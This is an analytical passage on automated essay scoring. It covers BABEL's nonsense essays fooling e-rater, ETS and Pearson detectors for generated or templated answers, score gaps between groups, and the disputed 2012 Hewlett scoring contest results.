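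Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, over four weeks of weekly meetings. They based the design largely on Attali and Burstein's published account of e-rater V.2. The user enters one to three keywords, and the program generates random sentences around them, which look roughly grammatical and are full of long, rare words. One of the essays that earned a 6 contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

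Perelman says ETS would allow access to e-rater only if it could review any resulting publication. The team instead paid to use ScoreItNow, a practice website where e-rater scores answers to GRE questions. BABEL normally produces about 500 words, but the site accepted up to 1,000, and Perelman knew that e-rater rewarded length. To make longer essays, he generated two texts from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs at random.

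Thirty-eight essays received scores, half on the issue task and half on the argument task. Sixteen got a 6, and none got less than a 4. The table below groups the published results by length.

| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558 to 946 | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |
| 955 to 998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Fourteen of the 16 top scores went to essays of 950 to 999 words. Two passages of nonsense together reliably scored higher than one, although the second added no meaning. Length can't fully explain the scores, though, because even the shortest essay, at 481 words, got a 4. The vocabulary and sentence structure must have raised the scores too.

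Another essay got no score because, at 1,071 words, it was over the limit. It was the only one that a safeguard stopped. The site returned the top-scoring essays with comments such as "articulates a clear and insightful position".

ScoreItNow used only e-rater, but the GRE also used human raters. Wendler and Bridgeman describe a rule that used e-rater only to check a human rater's score. If the two scores were close, the human score stood, and if not, a second person read the essay, so the final score always came from people. The ETS web page that Perelman quotes in 2020 gives a different rule, which averages the human and e-rater scores when they agree closely. A BABEL essay would presumably go to a second reader under either rule. An essay that used a smaller trick might not, and if e-rater slightly overrated it, the averaging rule would leave half of the excess in the final score.

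BABEL's essays also got high scores from the three other scoring engines that the team could use. They could not test BABEL on the Intelligent Essay Assessor, the scorer that came closest to reference matching. In 2012 its owner, Pearson, turned down a reporter's request to give Perelman access, on the grounds that Perelman wanted to show why it didn't work.

### The detector

By then e-rater already had filters, which ETS calls advisories. On a high-stakes test, an advisory usually sends the essay to a human rater. After the 2001 study, ETS added advisories for the kind of repetition that had fooled e-rater so well, and others look for essays that share very little vocabulary with the question. Perelman also lists advisories for essays that are too short or too long, restate the question, or have a structure the program can't parse. *Evaluating the Advisory Flags and Machine Scoring Difficulty*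 (Zhang, Chen and Ruan, 2016) found that some advisories were more consistent than others at picking out essays that e-rater and human raters were likely to score differently.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, used BABEL to generate more than 106,000 essays from 100 questions, drawn from five writing tasks on high-stakes tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of the essays a 4 or a 5, and none triggered an advisory. The filter for off-topic essays was unlikely to catch them because BABEL works keywords from the question into its text. A 2016 version with new measures of coherence and grammar gave many more 3s on three of the tasks, but it made no difference on a task that asks for a summary of two sources. ETS's own researchers thus confirmed Perelman's result on a far larger scale, and they wrote that the scores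 were still much higher than the essays deserved.

Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier on about 165,000 essays to tell BABEL essays from sincere ones. They tested it on another 41,260, and it made no mistakes. They had chosen sincere essays with a similar spread of e-rater scores, so the classifier couldn't rely on high scores to identify BABEL essays.

The classifier used the same features that e-rater uses for scoring, and the features that earned BABEL essays high scores also made them detectable. E-rater's weighted average doesn't account for whether an essay's vocabulary is too unusual to be real, but the classifier could learn where the normal range ends. On all five tasks, BABEL essays and sincere essays had practically no overlap in vocabulary values and very little in average word length.

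Cahill and colleagues ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real tests to see how often it would flag honest writers. They report in their abstract that it flagged 76, but their counts for the five tasks add up to 90, and 76 is the count for the summary task alone. Even 90 is only about one essay in 4,800. Human raters had given one of these essays a 2 and the rest a 1, a 0 or no score. One flagged essay mentions the "perusing sectiom", presumably meaning the reading section, so a few candidates may have been swapping in rarer words themselves.

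Cahill and colleagues do not list the two features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of graded essays among the features of these versions of e-rater. The GRE had also adopted the generic model, which leaves those features out. Resemblance to good essays therefore contributed nothing to the scores in the ETS experiment, and probably nothing to Perelman's 16 top scores. BABEL's scores are evidence about length and vocabulary as proxies for quality. A comparison with graded essays might have lowered the scores of BABEL's essays, since few candidates answering a question about a theatre write about pendulums and remuneration.

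### Perelman's answer

Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem", because no student can run BABEL during an exam. But students can pad their essays and memorise long words, and Perelman argues that test preparation companies already teach them to. For example, in the early 1980s, readers of placement essays at Brooklyn College found a batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in paragraph after paragraph. The readers spotted the coaching at once, but Perelman expects a program would have rewarded it.

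FairTest's *Testing Computerized Writing Exams (expanded)* has a more recent story about a pupil whose school used an ETS scoring system. The pupil's essay got the top score of 4, although its opening paragraph repeated the sentence "I just wanted to see if this computer program worked". The other seven paragraphs may have been good. The source is also hardly neutral, because FairTest campaigns against the misuse of standardised tests and the pupil's mother was a leading test reformer.

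Cahill and colleagues agree that no student is likely to write anything as incoherent as a BABEL essay. They also don't dispute that the detector leaves e-rater's scoring unchanged. It adds a warning to the nonsense essays, but almost all of those for the summary task still receive 5s. Perelman is right that the detector doesn't give e-rater any understanding of meaning. But his experiment can't show how much a student would gain from using the same tactics in moderation, because every essay in it was entirely nonsense.

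### Smaller doses

Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014), in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, tested a strategy that a candidate could plausibly use, memorising a list of impressive synonyms to use in the exam. They took real GRE essays and had a program replace up to 5% of the words, picked at random, with longer and rarer ones. According to Cahill and colleagues, 80% to 90% of the essays kept the same score, and only a fraction scored higher.

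Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. The objection is fair, and may be stronger than Perelman makes it. The label for vocabulary sophistication in the ETS feature list suggests that e-rater used a median, the value for the middle word when an essay's words are ranked by rarity. Changing one word in twenty hardly moves the median, but using mostly rare words raises it a lot. If the scores were whole numbers, rounding would also have hidden small gains. However, a candidate who replaced many more words from memory, under time pressure and on an unfamiliar topic, would probably start to make mistakes and lose marks. The study is good evidence that light use of this tactic rarely raises a score, but it doesn't rule out gains from heavier use or from combining it with other tactics.

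Combinations are the subject of a patent application that ETS filed in the same year. Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2014), in *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, propose taking a set of real answers, altering them automatically and measuring the score lift:

score lift = average score of the altered answers − average score of the original answers

In their example, the program could repeat an answer once or twice, add 15 or 30 words from the question, and add up to 30 words from a list of academic vocabulary. Counting the option to leave each of these out, there were 54 combinations, which they tested on three scoring engines using ten questions. On the weakest engine, repeating the answer twice raised scores by 0.18 points on average, but the best combination raised the average score by more than a point on four of the ten questions. Repetition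 raised scores less on the other two engines, although all three gave some credit for words copied from the question.

Part of the difference between 0.18 and a full point comes from selecting the best combination on the most vulnerable questions. The engines are identified only by initials, so these results may not be for e-rater. Still, a developer who tests each trick separately could badly underestimate how much a well-coached student can gain by combining several. The method is also more practical than the 2001 challenge because a developer can run it on thousands of real answers before a scorer goes into use, without recruiting people to write new ones.

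### What filters can and cannot catch

A filter works well when a trick leaves traces that honest writing almost never has, such as repeated paragraphs or BABEL's vocabulary. On a test with human raters, a false alarm also does little harm, because at worst a person reads a sincere essay. Where there are no human raters, as on a practice website, Cahill and colleagues suggest giving flagged essays a 0. An honest writer flagged by mistake would then get no credit for the essay.

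The classifier's perfect record applies to essays from the generator it was trained on. Someone could alter BABEL to use more ordinary words until its essays fell within the normal range. Those essays might well get past the detector, but they would also lose some of the credit e-rater gave for rare words. The detector would then reduce what a cheat can gain but not eliminate it. It would do less to prevent padding, since sincere essays can be long too.

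Developers can also look for anything unusual rather than for particular tricks. *Improving performance of automated scoring* proposes using how well an essay fits the training essays as a measure of confidence, so that people can score the doubtful ones. This could catch a trick that nobody has thought of yet, if it produces extreme values.

Cahill and colleagues tried a measure aimed more directly at nonsense. They used word embeddings to calculate how closely each pair of content words in an essay was related, and averaged the results. On one opinion task, BABEL essays averaged 0.093 and sincere essays 0.132, with very little overlap. On the summary task, the averages were 0.093 and 0.103, and the scores overlapped so much that a cut-off strict enough to catch most of the nonsense would also have caught many sincere essays.

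Even a perfect version of this measure would miss other tricks. A repeated paragraph would pass, because its words are as closely related the second time as the first. McGee's backwards history of the Depression would also pass, because Roosevelt and the stock market crash are related topics whatever the writer claims about them.

Developers also tend to add filters only after someone has found a trick. BABEL appeared in 2014, and ETS published its detector in 2018. Cahill and colleagues call this a common pattern and accept that developers depend partly on outsiders to find the weaknesses. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, note that automated scorers often match trained human raters but have frequently proved vulnerable to features unrelated to what the test measures.

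Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable text is harder to detect than anything BABEL writes, but they add that it might not fool e-rater as successfully.

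## Memorised essays and score gaps in real exams

Some candidates memorise several paragraphs before an exam. ETS found signs of this when it compared e-rater's scores with human scores country by country. These essays came from graduate school applicants, so they are better evidence of what happens in practice than the staged attacks. But nobody recorded which essays contained memorised text, so the causes of the score gaps are harder to establish.

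### Where e-rater and human raters disagreed

ETS began using e-rater on the GRE in 2008, after testing whether it could replace one of the two people who scored each essay. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2012) describe this test, which used more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007, in *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts*. Across all test-takers, e-rater's average score differed from the human average by only 0.01 standard deviations on the issue task and 0.02 on the argument task (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread).

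Two groups did not fit this pattern. For test-takers in China, e-rater's average on the issue task was up to 0.60 standard deviations above the human average. For African American test-takers, its average on the argument task was up to 0.18 standard deviations below. Wendler and Bridgeman summarise another 2012 study, by Brent Bridgeman, Catherine Trapani and Yigal Attali, that found similar gaps. On the six-point scale, issue essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from human raters. Argument essays by African American test-takers averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from human raters.

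Resemblance to graded essays probably did not contribute to the larger gap, because the model that Ramineni and colleagues recommended for the issue task left out e-rater's two resemblance features. Their recommended model for the argument task included them. The Chinese scores are therefore evidence about proxies such as length and organization, while the African American scores may be partly due to the comparison with graded essays.

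### Why essays from China scored higher

Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali suggested that coaching schools in mainland China were teaching candidates to memorise large chunks of generic, grammatical text. Human raters might notice that a passage was slightly off topic and mark the essay down, while e-rater would give credit for its grammar and structure.

*A Few More e-rater Notes*, a post on the teacher's blog TOEFL Resources, explains how such coaching works for the TOEFL. The student memorises the sentence "To begin with, ____ can improve our overall physical condition", followed by a fixed remark about the importance of health. Five or six such openings, on subjects like careers and creativity, cover most questions. If the student uses them in both body paragraphs, 15 or 20 percent of the essay will be in perfect English.

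The comparison with Taiwan gives the coaching explanation some support. A follow-up study by Chaitanya Ramineni, David Williamson and Vincent Weng, also in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, used essays from 2009 and 2010. The table shows its results for the issue task.

| Test-takers | Human average | E-rater average | E-rater minus human, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 2.96 | 3.41 | 0.68 |
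| India | 2.99 | 3.06 | 0.09 |
| Japan | 3.18 | 3.16 | −0.02 |
| Korea | 2.81 | 2.84 | 0.02 |
| Taiwan | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| African American | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

Mainland China and Taiwan share a language, so the habits of Chinese speakers writing in English can't be the whole explanation. E-rater doesn't simply overrate weak essays either, since human raters gave even lower scores to the essays from Korea and Taiwan. But coaching is only one of many differences between candidates from mainland China and Taiwan, who may also have learned to write essays differently at school.

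The gap for mainland China was smaller on the argument task. Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali took this as support for their explanation, because generic text is harder to fit into a critique of one particular argument. The scoring model may also have reduced the gap. If the argument scores came from the kind of model that ETS recommended for that task, they partly reflected similarity to the vocabulary of good essays on the same topic, and generic text would have earned little credit for that.

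The follow-up study also found that issue essays from mainland China were longer than average, scored higher for organization and used more sophisticated words, but had more errors in grammar, usage and mechanics. Even if candidates had memorised correct English, they still had to write the rest themselves and could make errors there. E-rater measures errors as a rate, so memorised text can also lower the error rate without removing any errors. If a candidate writes 150 words with nine errors, the rate is six per 100 words. Adding 150 correct words from memory halves it to three.

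These features could also produce a gap without any memorisation. *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans* (Ramineni and Williamson, 2018) found that human raters seemed to apply conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. A human rater might decide that an essay full of serious errors can't get more than a 3, however long it is. In e-rater's sum, extra length can make up for the errors. A candidate who wrote a long, well-organised essay with many mistakes would get a higher score from e-rater than from a person, even if every word was original.

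Expert raters rescored 90 of the issue essays from China on which e-rater and the original raters differed most. The review, which also covered 313 argument essays from three groups, suggested that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued length and occasionally undervalued content. Because the researchers picked the most extreme cases, these findings help explain large gaps but may not explain typical ones.

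Human raters tend to reward length too. In a set of GRE essays of 800 to 1,000 words that the old length limit would have excluded, raters gave a 6 to 35% of the essays on the issue task and 74% of those on the argument task. For most candidates, writing a lot in the time allowed is a sign of fluency, but it is a much weaker one if the candidate memorised part of the essay.

### Testing the effect of shell text

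ETS researchers use the term "shell" for prefabricated language that can hold an essay together whatever its topic. Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues (2013), in *Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy*, built a program to detect shell text, ran it on more than 200,000 GRE essays, and compared its results with the judgements of two scoring experts. They then used the program to choose essays for rescoring and found no evidence that shell text had affected the original scores. The new scores were lower overall, however, which suggests that the original raters had been lenient.

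The original scores came from people, so the study shows only that human raters were probably not giving extra credit for shell text. It doesn't test whether e-rater was. It also doesn't support the idea that human raters mark memorised text down, but the coaching explanation doesn't depend on that, because e-rater's score will still be higher if it gives credit for a memorised paragraph that people ignore. TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four* describes an ETS study that reached a similar conclusion, that human raters treated shell text neutrally, while e-rater wasn't trained to and might be overscoring it.

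A more direct test would be to remove the shell text from essays written in mainland China and have both e-rater and human raters rescore them. If memorisation is the main cause, most of the gap should disappear. If the main cause is that length offsets errors in e-rater's scoring, long essays with many errors but little shell text should show the gap too. There is good evidence that e-rater overvalued long essays with many errors. Memorisation is a plausible reason why essays from mainland China were like that, but these studies don't show how much of the gap it explains.

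### Why African American test-takers scored lower

The gap for African American test-takers was smaller but in one respect more worrying, because e-rater gave them lower scores than human raters did. E-rater may have penalised good writing for differing from the norm. This is consistent with the expert review's finding that e-rater sometimes undervalues content, since a strong argument in a short or plainly worded essay would lose marks.

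E-rater may also have counted features of African American English as errors that human raters overlooked. Its comparison with graded essays may have lowered some scores because good essays used different words from the graded ones. The human raters may also have been too generous. The average gap isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, or even to tell how many people were affected. A gap of 0.2 points could mean that e-rater slightly underrated most of the essays, or that it underrated one in ten by two points.

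To find out, researchers would need a measure of writing ability that is independent of both scores, such as graded university coursework. If African American students wrote better coursework than other students with the same e-rater score, that would be evidence that e-rater underrated them. Ramineni and colleagues built argument models with and without the resemblance features, so comparing the score gap under each model would show whether those features contributed to it. To test whether e-rater penalises unusual writing, researchers could take essays that experts consider equally good and check whether e-rater's scores fall as the essays become less like its training essays.

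### The check-score procedure

Because of these gaps, ETS decided not to average e-rater's score with a human score. It used e-rater only to decide which essays needed a second human reader. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, the procedure worked as follows:

1. A trained rater reads the essay and gives it a score.
2. E-rater scores the same essay, unless an advisory flag sends it straight to a second person.
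3. If the two scores differ by half a point or less, the human score stands.
4. If they differ by more than half a point, a second person reads the essay, and its score is the average of the two human scores.
5. If the two people differ by more than a point, a third person reads it, and its score is the average of the two closest human scores.

In some accounts, e-rater's rounded score must instead match the human score exactly. This is almost the same rule, because a machine score within half a point of 4 rounds to 4.

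ETS normally allows two human raters to differ by a full point, but it set a stricter limit of half a point for e-rater because at that limit no group's scores differed enough to cause concern. ETS expected that about 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays would still need more than one human reader. Two people had previously read every essay, so this would still eliminate more than half of the second readings.

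Bridgeman had tested the idea on 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. He judged how well different procedures worked on one sitting by using the scores from the other, which were based on at least four human ratings.

| Scoring of each essay | Total within half a point of the other sitting | Total within one point |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 72.9% | 92.5% |
| One person, with e-rater as a check | 75.5% | 93.9% |
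| Two people | 76.6% | 94.0% |
| One person and e-rater combined | 77.7% | 94.2% |

Combining the human and machine scores gave slightly better results than the other procedures, including using two people. But these percentages cover all the test-takers, most of whom belonged to groups for which e-rater's average was about right. A procedure can improve accuracy overall while giving one group an advantage. If a person gives an essay a 3 and e-rater gives it a 3.4, the check-score procedure leaves the score at 3, whereas averaging raises it to 3.2.

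E-rater still has some influence under the check-score procedure, because it determines which human scores are checked by a second rater. Suppose an essay with a lot of memorised text deserves a 3, but e-rater gives it a 4. If the first rater correctly gives it a 3, a second rater reads it and might raise the score. If the first rater mistakenly gives it a 4, there is no second reading. Mistakes in the candidate's favour are therefore more likely to go uncorrected. The effect seems to be small, since ETS found no worrying differences between groups when it simulated the procedure.

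ETS also tried to make memorisation less useful. It developed software to detect essays that closely resemble other candidates' essays, and it rewrote its questions to be more specific. For example, a candidate might have to identify an argument's unstated assumptions instead of simply discussing the argument. In a trial with 17,356 essays, e-rater's agreement with human raters was about as good on the new questions as on the old ones. The trial can't show whether the new questions discourage memorisation, because the participants were volunteers whose results didn't count.

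ETS seems to have dropped the check-score procedure since then. Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) argued in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* for counting e-rater's score towards the result. An ETS web page that Perelman quoted in 2020 and the admissions company Inspira Advantage (2026) describe the same averaging rule, but the test-preparation company PowerScore describes the older procedure. If ETS now averages the scores, it matters whether the gap for mainland China still exists.

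### Templates on the Pearson Test of English

Memorised text is potentially more valuable on PTE Academic, a Pearson English test for university admission, work or residency, because a computer does most of the scoring. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes candidates memorising templates, which are prewritten answers with gaps for the topic. One essay template begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology", and the candidate adds almost nothing except the topic. In a template for describing a picture aloud, the speaker lists three colours and three numbers. Some candidates choose the colours in advance, regardless of the picture, though Hughes and Clesham say such answers don't score very well.

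In 2022 Pearson introduced software that gives each answer a gaming score from 0 to 1, based partly on its similarity to known templates. Answers that score above a threshold receive no marks. The software works much like a reference-matching check, except that close agreement with the stored texts counts against the candidate. It can make the same kinds of mistake, by missing a template that isn't in the collection or penalising an honest writer who uses the same stock phrases.

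Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025) describe such a detector in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*. The program splits known templates into pieces and looks for matching passages in the essay, allowing for small changes in spelling or wording. It does the same with the text of the question. It then counts the unmatched words, both in total and as a percentage, and a classifier uses these counts to decide whether the essay relies heavily on templates. Pearson can add a new template to the list without retraining the classifier.

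On 106 test essays, the detector flagged 32 of the 55 (58%) that people had labelled as heavily templated, and none of the other 51. That is encouraging, but 51 essays are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one such essay in 20 would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of 51.

Hughes and Clesham report a larger check on 2,000 essays. Two human raters agreed on 1,530 of them, including 16 that both raters cleared but the software flagged. Pearson reviewed those 16, found a lot of template text in all of them, and concluded that the software had been right. The check leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, where an honest writer is probably most at risk. Pearson also knew what the software had decided when it reviewed the 16 essays. Since a flag meant a score of zero, an independent review would have been more convincing.

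People aren't reliable judges of templates either. Two raters who labelled another 4,000 essays agreed on 77% of them. Samant and colleagues explain that raters often give the candidate the benefit of the doubt when they first see a template, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words several times. Software that compares thousands of essays has an advantage here, but it may still miss a template that a tutor has written for a single student, a problem that TOEFL Resources raises in *On Topic Templates Other Delights*.

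Detection rates rose each time Pearson released a new version of the detector, then fell as candidates switched to other templates. Influencers told their followers that the "algorithm had changed". In more of their videos, they now say that a template isn't enough, and that candidates must write about the topic, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and avoid errors. A candidate who follows this advice is doing much of what the test is supposed to measure.

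### More human scoring on the PTE, less on the TOEFL

In 2024 Pearson added human raters to score the content of two speaking tasks, describing an image and retelling a lecture. *Latest Update*, from the agency Western Overseas, gives the starting date as 4 November. The rater sees whether the software found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If the rater and the software disagree about the content score, a senior rater decides. This lets Pearson act on doubtful cases without automatically giving them zero.

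Pearson's *PTE changes 2025* says that people and software now both score content on seven of the test's 22 question types, including the essay. Before the change, Pearson compared the old and new methods on 998 people in a field test, and the speaking scores from the two methods correlated at 0.95. This suggests that the change makes little difference to most candidates, but it is much weaker evidence about the few who rely on templates. The raters in the field test also didn't see the software's evidence, which they would see in the real exam.

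The TOEFL seems to be moving the other way. The blog TOEFL Resources quotes an older rule under which e-rater and at least one person scored every essay, and another person read it only if their scores differed by 1.5 points or more on a five-point scale. The blog called this far too loose and noted that e-rater also overrated Chinese candidates on the TOEFL, though by less than on the GRE.

ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* says that an AI engine will score the speaking and writing answers on the new version of the test, and that human ratings remain important because the engine learns from them. Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT* says that both people and AI evaluate the answers. Both can be true if people score only some of the answers, and TOEFL Resources' *Possible Change to TOEFL Speaking Scoring Weird* quotes an ETS document saying that human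 raters "review a sample of the machine-scored responses".

If that is how the new TOEFL works, most memorised essays that fool the engine will never reach a human rater. ETS could still use the human scores to check whether the engine overrates candidates from particular countries, as long as it chooses the sample at random and the raters don't see the engine's scores first.

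## The 2012 scoring contest and the limits of agreement with human raters

Developers usually test a scoring program by comparing its scores with those of human raters. The largest public comparison was the Automated Student Assessment Prize, which the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, sponsored in 2012. Journalists reported that machines had scored essays as well as people. Perelman disputed the result, and part of the dispute matters beyond the contest, because a program can agree closely with human raters without measuring what the test is meant to measure.

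### The essays and the programs

The organisers gathered 22,029 answers that pupils in six American states had written to eight questions on state tests. Human raters had already scored them. The organisers gave developers 60% of the answers, with their scores, for training and held back the rest for testing. Mark Shermis, an education researcher at the University of Akron, and Ben Hamner, a data scientist, presented the results in April 2012. The results came from 4,343 of the held-back answers, between 304 and 601 for each question.

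Nine developers took part, including ETS, Pearson's essay-scoring division and Carnegie Mellon University (Education Week, 2012). A second contest, on the data science competition website Kaggle, was open to anyone and offered $100,000 in prizes.

The programs worked in different ways, and the results don't show how much any score depended on resemblance to graded essays. The contest is therefore better evidence about agreement between programs and human raters than about reference matching.

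### Quadratic weighted kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of essays to which two raters give the same score. It treats a miss by one point and a miss by five alike, and it gives credit for matches that would happen by chance. Quadratic weighted kappa, which the open contest used to rank its entries, corrects for both:

κ = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² × O(i,j)] ÷ [Σ (i − j)² × E(i,j)]

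O(i,j) is the number of essays that the first rater scored i and the second scored j. E(i,j) is the number we would expect if each rater's scores were shuffled at random among the essays. It equals the number of essays that the first rater scored i, times the number that the second scored j, divided by the total number of essays. Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

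Suppose a person and two programs score the same ten essays, and each gives three 1s, four 2s and three 3s. Each program matches the person on six essays. Program A misses the other four by one point each, so its top sum is 4 × 1² = 4. Program B misses them by two points each, so its top sum is 4 × 2² = 16. Chance alone would produce 4.8 misses by one point and 1.8 by two points, so the bottom sum for both programs is 4.8 × 1² + 1.8 × 2² = 12. Program A's kappa is therefore 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. Program B's is 1 − 16/12, or −0.33, which is worse than chance, even though both programs have 60% exact agreement.

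On a long scale, kappa can be high even when exact matches are rare. On the contest's seventh question, the two human raters gave the same score only 28% of the time, but their kappa was 0.72.

### Main results

The organisers compared each program's scores with the resolved score, the final score they derived from the two human ratings. They derived it differently for different questions, and this mattered. The second question had two scores, one for ideas and style and one for grammar and spelling. The table gives quadratic weighted kappas.

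| Question | Two human raters with each other | Median program with resolved score | Best program with resolved score | Resolved score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | Sum of both ratings |
| 2, ideas and style | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 | First rating |
| 2, grammar and spelling | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | First rating |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | Higher rating |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 | Higher rating |
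| 5 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.82 | Higher rating |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | Higher rating |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.84 | Sum of both ratings |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.73 | Sum, sometimes with a third rating |

By this measure, the median program's agreement was higher than the raters' on five of the nine scores and lower on four. By exact agreement, it was higher only on questions 5 and 6.

Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones. The University of Akron went further in its press release, announcing "virtually identical levels of accuracy". Shermis was more cautious in a later article, *State-Of-The-Art Automated Essay Scoring* (2014), which covers both contests. He reported that the programs did well on five of seven measures and came close to human raters on the other two, and said their future role would depend on further validity studies.

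### An unequal comparison

Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that the comparison favoured the machines. Human raters had to match each other, while the programs had to match the resolved score. On questions 3 to 6, the resolved score was the higher of the two human ratings whenever they differed by a point.

If an essay is halfway between a 3 and a 4, its two raters are equally likely to give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4. The raters agree in two of these four cases, but if the resolved score is the higher rating, it is a 4 in three of them. A program that gives every such essay a 4 will therefore match the resolved score 75% of the time, while the raters match each other 50% of the time, even though the program is no better at judging essays.

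The averages suggest that the programs learned to give higher scores than the individual raters. On question 5, the two raters' averages were 2.31 and 2.35, and the resolved score averaged 2.51. The programs' averages ranged from 2.44 to 2.54.

But the higher-rating rule can't explain the whole pattern. The median program trailed the raters on questions 3 and 4, which used the rule, and beat them on questions 1, 7 and 8, which did not. Those last three questions have a milder bias, though Perelman treats them as free of this one. Their reference score is the sum of two ratings, which is more reliable than either rating alone, so a program will correlate more strongly with the sum than with a single rater. If the two raters are equally good, the correlation is higher by a factor of √(2 ÷ (1 + r)), where r is the correlation between the raters.

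On question 1, the raters' scores correlated with each other at r = 0.73, so the factor is about 1.08. The median program correlated with the sum at 0.80, which means it would have correlated with a single rater at about 0.74. The same correction puts the program at 0.72 on question 7, where the raters also correlated at 0.72, and at 0.63 on question 8, where the raters correlated at 0.61. After the correction, the programs are no longer ahead on these questions, but they agree with a human rater about as well as a second rater does.

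Only Question 2 allows a direct comparison, because its resolved score was the first rater's score. The second rater had a higher kappa than every program on both parts.

The median program was therefore about as good as a second rater on three questions and clearly worse on one. It was also worse on two questions where the rule favoured it, and it did better on two others only because of the rule. This was impressive for software in 2012, but it doesn't support the claim that machines had matched people in general. According to Perelman's *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017), Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang of ETS reanalysed the data in 2016 and concluded that the human raters were more reliable. ETS sells the essay-scoring program e-rater, so they had no obvious reason to favour the humans.

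### Perelman's other objections

Perelman also complains that much of the contest had little to do with essays. On five of the eight questions, answers averaged between 99 and 173 words, or about a paragraph. The organisers had removed the paragraph breaks from the longer answers, so the programs could not use those breaks to judge structure.

On questions 3 to 6, raters scored how well pupils had understood a reading passage, and the scoring guides did not cover writing ability. For question 6, pupils had to describe the obstacles that the builders of the Empire State Building faced in letting airships dock there. The scoring notes listed eight, including flammable gases and violent air currents. Although Perelman had last taken a programming class in 1967, he was fairly confident that he could write a program to score these answers well by counting key words and their synonyms.

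That program would be a reference-matching check, which might be reasonable for this question because a pupil who names the right obstacles has probably understood the passage. But its success would not be evidence that a computer can score writing.

The last objection is that Shermis and Hamner ran no tests of statistical significance. Nine programs, nine scores and five measures of agreement give 405 results, and some will look good by luck. This is a good reason to distrust the best program's result on any one question, especially with only a few hundred essays, but luck matters less for the median.

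Shermis told Inside Higher Ed in March 2013 that the criticisms mostly didn't add up, and accused Perelman of criticizing from the sidelines while others did research. He conceded that he had not run a regression analysis, a condition he said he had accepted in order to test the companies' software. He said anyone with the right skills could take the work further. The team later released the test scores of seven of the nine programs, which made reanalysis possible. Shermis has also disputed how much the higher-rating rule mattered.

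Some people deciding whether to use automated scoring misread the results. In 2015 an evaluation for Australia's national school tests stated that every program agreed with the raters more closely than the raters agreed with each other. The table shows that this is false. Smarter Balanced, a group of American states developing new school tests, became more cautious. In 2010 it planned for machines to score all the writing, but by 2013 it expected people to score 40% of the writing section because the technology had improved more slowly than it had hoped.

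### What agreement leaves out

Attali and Burstein objected that a scorer can come close to human scores by measuring only length. That objection would still apply even if the programs had matched the raters on every question. Kappa depends only on the scores, so Program A in the example above would get 0.67 whether it analysed arguments or counted words.

The contest produced a similar case. MetaMetrics entered a program that measured general text complexity and, unlike the others, did not adapt to the question. It was the weakest of the nine. But on question 8 its kappa with the resolved score was 0.63, while the human raters' kappa with each other was 0.61. Correcting for the summed ratings would put the program slightly behind a second rater, with a correlation of about 0.56 against 0.61, which is still close for a program that did not take the question into account.

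The raters' own inconsistency limits how high agreement can go. Even a perfect measure of quality can't be expected to correlate with one rater's scores at more than √r, where r is the correlation between two equally good raters. If r is 0.65, the limit is about 0.81, so a program can agree with raters better than they agree with each other. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) cite a case in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* in which Page's program did so. On essays by prospective teachers, the median correlation was 0.72 between the program and a human reader and 0.65 between two human readers. The program may have been no better at judging writing, because its scores could have correlated more highly just by having less random error.

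A program and its raters may also make the same mistakes. Powers and colleagues point out that human and automated scores could both depend partly on something irrelevant to good writing, such as length. Fitting a program to human scores makes this more likely, because the program learns whatever the raters reward, including things they shouldn't.

Attali and Burstein report that in 1998 Randy Bennett and Isaac Bejar urged developers not to treat human ratings as the standard for judging automated scoring. Human raters are highly fallible, and a developer who keeps adjusting a program to match their ratings may end up with a worse program than necessary.

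### Comparing test scores with students' other writing

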